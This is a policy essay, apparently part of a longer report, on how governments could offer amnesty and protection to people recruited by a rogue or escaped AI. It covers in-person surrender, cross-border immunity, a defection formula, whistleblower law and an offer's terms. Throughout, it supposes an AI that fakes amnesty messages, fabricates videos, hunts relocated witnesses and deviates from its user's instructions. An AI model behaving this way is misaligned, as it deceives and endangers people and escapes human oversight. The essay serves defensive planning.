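A rogue AI could announce a false amnesty to see which recruits accept it, or discredit a real one by circulating a fabricated video of a defector in handcuffs. After a few such tricks, recruits might ignore every message about an amnesty, including the true ones.

The best reply is to let people surrender in person. An AI can fake a telephone call from a police officer far more easily than it can fake a staffed police station. If everyone knows they can walk into any station and ask for the amnesty, a recruit doesn't have to decide whether a message is genuine, or use a phone his employer may be monitoring. But the desk officer has to know what to do with him, or he may leave, as happened in the Vietnamese province whose officials weren't expecting anyone. A government would need to put instructions, preferably on paper,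 in every station before it announced the amnesty.

#### Recruits in many countries

An American promise of immunity doesn't bind Poland. If a courier in Warsaw moves a parcel for an AI whose servers are in Ohio, he may have broken the law in both countries. If he confesses to get immunity in one, prosecutors in the other could use the confession against him. Krook notes that Britain has been extending several of its corporate offences to conduct abroad, and suggests doing the same for other crimes that AI agents make easier across borders. Each extension adds a government that a recruit would need to trust.

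Most countries already belong to the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which encourages its members to consider lighter sentences or immunity for people who help the authorities. It also encourages them to make arrangements with each other when a person in one country can help the authorities in another. But it defines an organised criminal group as a structured group of at least three people, so an AI with a few taskers who have never heard of each other may not qualify. Countries could fix this with a short agreement to recognise each other's amnesties for minor acts. Even without one, a country could promise not to hand over its own residents for things they had reported.

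#### No agency with the job

If a tasker walked into a police station today and said he thought he had been working for a rogue AI, the officer would probably not know whom to call. Police investigate crimes, cybersecurity agencies protect networks, and the institutes that test AI models generally have no power to arrest anyone or grant amnesty. Each could reasonably think another agency should handle his case.

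This is the easiest of the problems to solve, because a government can name one office to handle it. The office would need investigators who understand AI, prosecutors with authority to grant immunity, and someone who can find a family a place to stay that night. It could be very small in years with few cases.

#### Events faster than prosecutors

Haggarty's case took more than eight years from his arrest in 2009 to his sentence. A rogue AI may need people for only a year or two, and information about a warehouse may be useful to investigators for only a few days. If each of several thousand taskers needed a separate decision from a prosecutor, most would still be waiting when the AI no longer needed them.

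One way around this is to make a tasker's immunity automatic, as it is for the first cartel member to confess, and to start it when an officer writes down the tasker's report. American cartel investigators also use markers, which let a firm reserve its place by giving a few basic facts and then fill in the details later. A recruit could similarly spend a few minutes making a report on the day and give a full interview the following week.

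Automatic immunity will let some people escape punishment they deserve, and a careless rule might let a murderer clear himself by filling in a form. Limiting automatic immunity to lesser acts and leaving serious crimes to a court would address this.

#### A state that may lose

The earlier comparison used one symbol, q, for the chance that the state keeps its promise. For an AI's recruit, it helps to separate two doubts. Let s be the chance that the state survives, and k the chance that a surviving state keeps its word. A state that has fallen can neither reward him nor punish him, so he gains by defecting when

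s[kR − (1 − k)P + aP] > W + dL

As before, R is what the state offers, P the punishment, a the chance that the authorities catch him if he stays, W the value of staying, and dL the expected harm from retaliation. The formula assumes that W and dL are the same whoever wins. This makes the state's offer look stronger than it is, because a victorious AI could take revenge more easily. The formula also leaves out the small chance that his own defection decides the outcome.

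The mafia member from the earlier example talks if he is 90% sure that the state will keep its word. But for him the bracket is 205 and the right side is 200, so he would defect only if he thought the state's chance of survival, s, was at least 98%. A front man for an AI in a similar position might stay loyal just because he had read a few gloomy news stories. For the tasker who has already finished his job and fears no retaliation, the right side is zero, so a lower s shrinks the promise and the threat equally and doesn't change his decision.

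A government that looks weak could still win over the front man by giving him part of the reward at once. If he puts its chance of survival at 80%, the left side falls to 164, and an immediate benefit worth 36 would make up the difference. He would have to be able to use it straight away, as he could with medical care, cash, or a safe place for his children that night. A statute could not provide this, because nobody would be left to enforce it if the government fell.

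Defenders would do better to make the offer early. In Malaya and Vietnam, more people surrendered when the government was doing well. If people had known about the offer for years, it could begin working in the first week of a conflict, before anyone had reason to think that the AI was winning.

### Protecting people from an employer that can search for faces

The Marshals' record comes from a time when a new name and a distant town could hide a family. MediaPost's *Social Media Threatens Witness Protection Programs* (2015) reports a warning from Phil Kowalick, who ran Australia's national witness protection programme for ten years, that hiding people this way was becoming harder. If a witness had appeared on social media under an old name, a chance photograph could reveal the new one. An AI could search for such photographs continuously, and it might also gain access to a relocated family's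 school and hospital records.

Couriers would seldom need to hide from the AI. People who rent its warehouses or direct its front companies would be in more danger, but there would be few enough that a government could house them on guarded sites, with their records on paper, until the emergency ended. Living this way would be unpleasant, especially for their children, and the government should tell recruits so before they agree.

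### What existing law covers

No law or published emergency plan from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer anything to people recruited by an AI. The new AI laws mostly put duties on the companies that build or sell the systems. Prosecutors could use their ordinary powers to make deals with individual recruits, but a recruit would have to come forward before knowing what terms he would get.

Whistleblower laws don't give recruits the protection they would need. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids the developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other Californian laws protect employees who report lawbreaking more generally. A courier whom an escaped model hired through a marketplace is not the developer's employee.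 He also fears prison and reprisals, which a ban on dismissing him would not prevent.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for companies and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of losing control of an AI. A recruit could use it to come forward. The law doesn't promise immunity for these reports, but the state could add such a promise.

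The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends them to people who report breaches of it. However, they mainly protect people from retaliation at work, and they don't excuse separate crimes committed before reporting. A freelance tasker might qualify for protection but could still go to prison for an arson he had committed.

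### The parts of a workable offer

An offer should cover anyone who worked for a rogue AI, paid or unpaid, knowingly or not, and anyone who suspects they did. Otherwise, the people with the most innocent jobs would have to prove they had worked for an AI before they could ask for help. Coerced helpers and former believers should qualify on the same terms, since the government wants their information just as much.

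The hardest choice is which acts the amnesty should forgive. Immunity could be automatic for carrying, buying, renting, photographing and opening accounts, including any strict liability offence involved. For arson or sabotage in which nobody was hurt, the law could require judges to reduce the sentence substantially. People who had killed, or had knowingly helped to make a weapon for mass killing, would get no immunity, but a court could still give them a lighter sentence for cooperating. Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC similarly separates crimes that the state can amnesty from graver ones, for which people who testify truthfully receive only a lighter punishment.

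The deadline has to be short enough to make people hurry and long enough for the news to reach them. A recruit might have 30 days from the announcement to report earlier jobs, and 72 hours to report any later job, counted from when he first had good reason to suspect the truth. Someone who missed the deadline could still earn a smaller reduction in punishment, because otherwise a courier who found out on day 32 would have good reason to keep quiet.

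In return, he should hand over his messages, payment details, addresses, account names and keys. The messages could be especially valuable early on. Krook gives the example of an agent that tells a tasker its human user asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another. A report of such a message might be the first sign that an AI has stopped following instructions. Immunity should depend on whether he told the truth, not on how useful his information was, because a courier can't know whether his locker matters. Extra money could go to people whose information leads to servers or equipment. Anyone who lied would lose everything he had been offered, which should discourage some of the fraud that troubled the Vietnamese bounty.

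A legislature should make the guarantee in a law passed before any emergency, and judges should be able to enforce it. Unlike American witnesses, recruits should be able to sue if the state fails to provide the protection it promised in writing. The money for the first year should already be in a fund that a new government can't easily cut. A future legislature could still repeal the law, but courts in many countries would be reluctant to let it revoke immunity that people had already earned.

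None of this gives the first recruit an example of someone who came forward and was all right. A government could start building a record of such cases now by making the same offer to people whom foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs hire online. If it promised leniency to anyone who reported an anonymous employer, and kept that promise for a few hundred young arsonists and couriers, an AI's first recruits could find out how the government had treated those who came forward.
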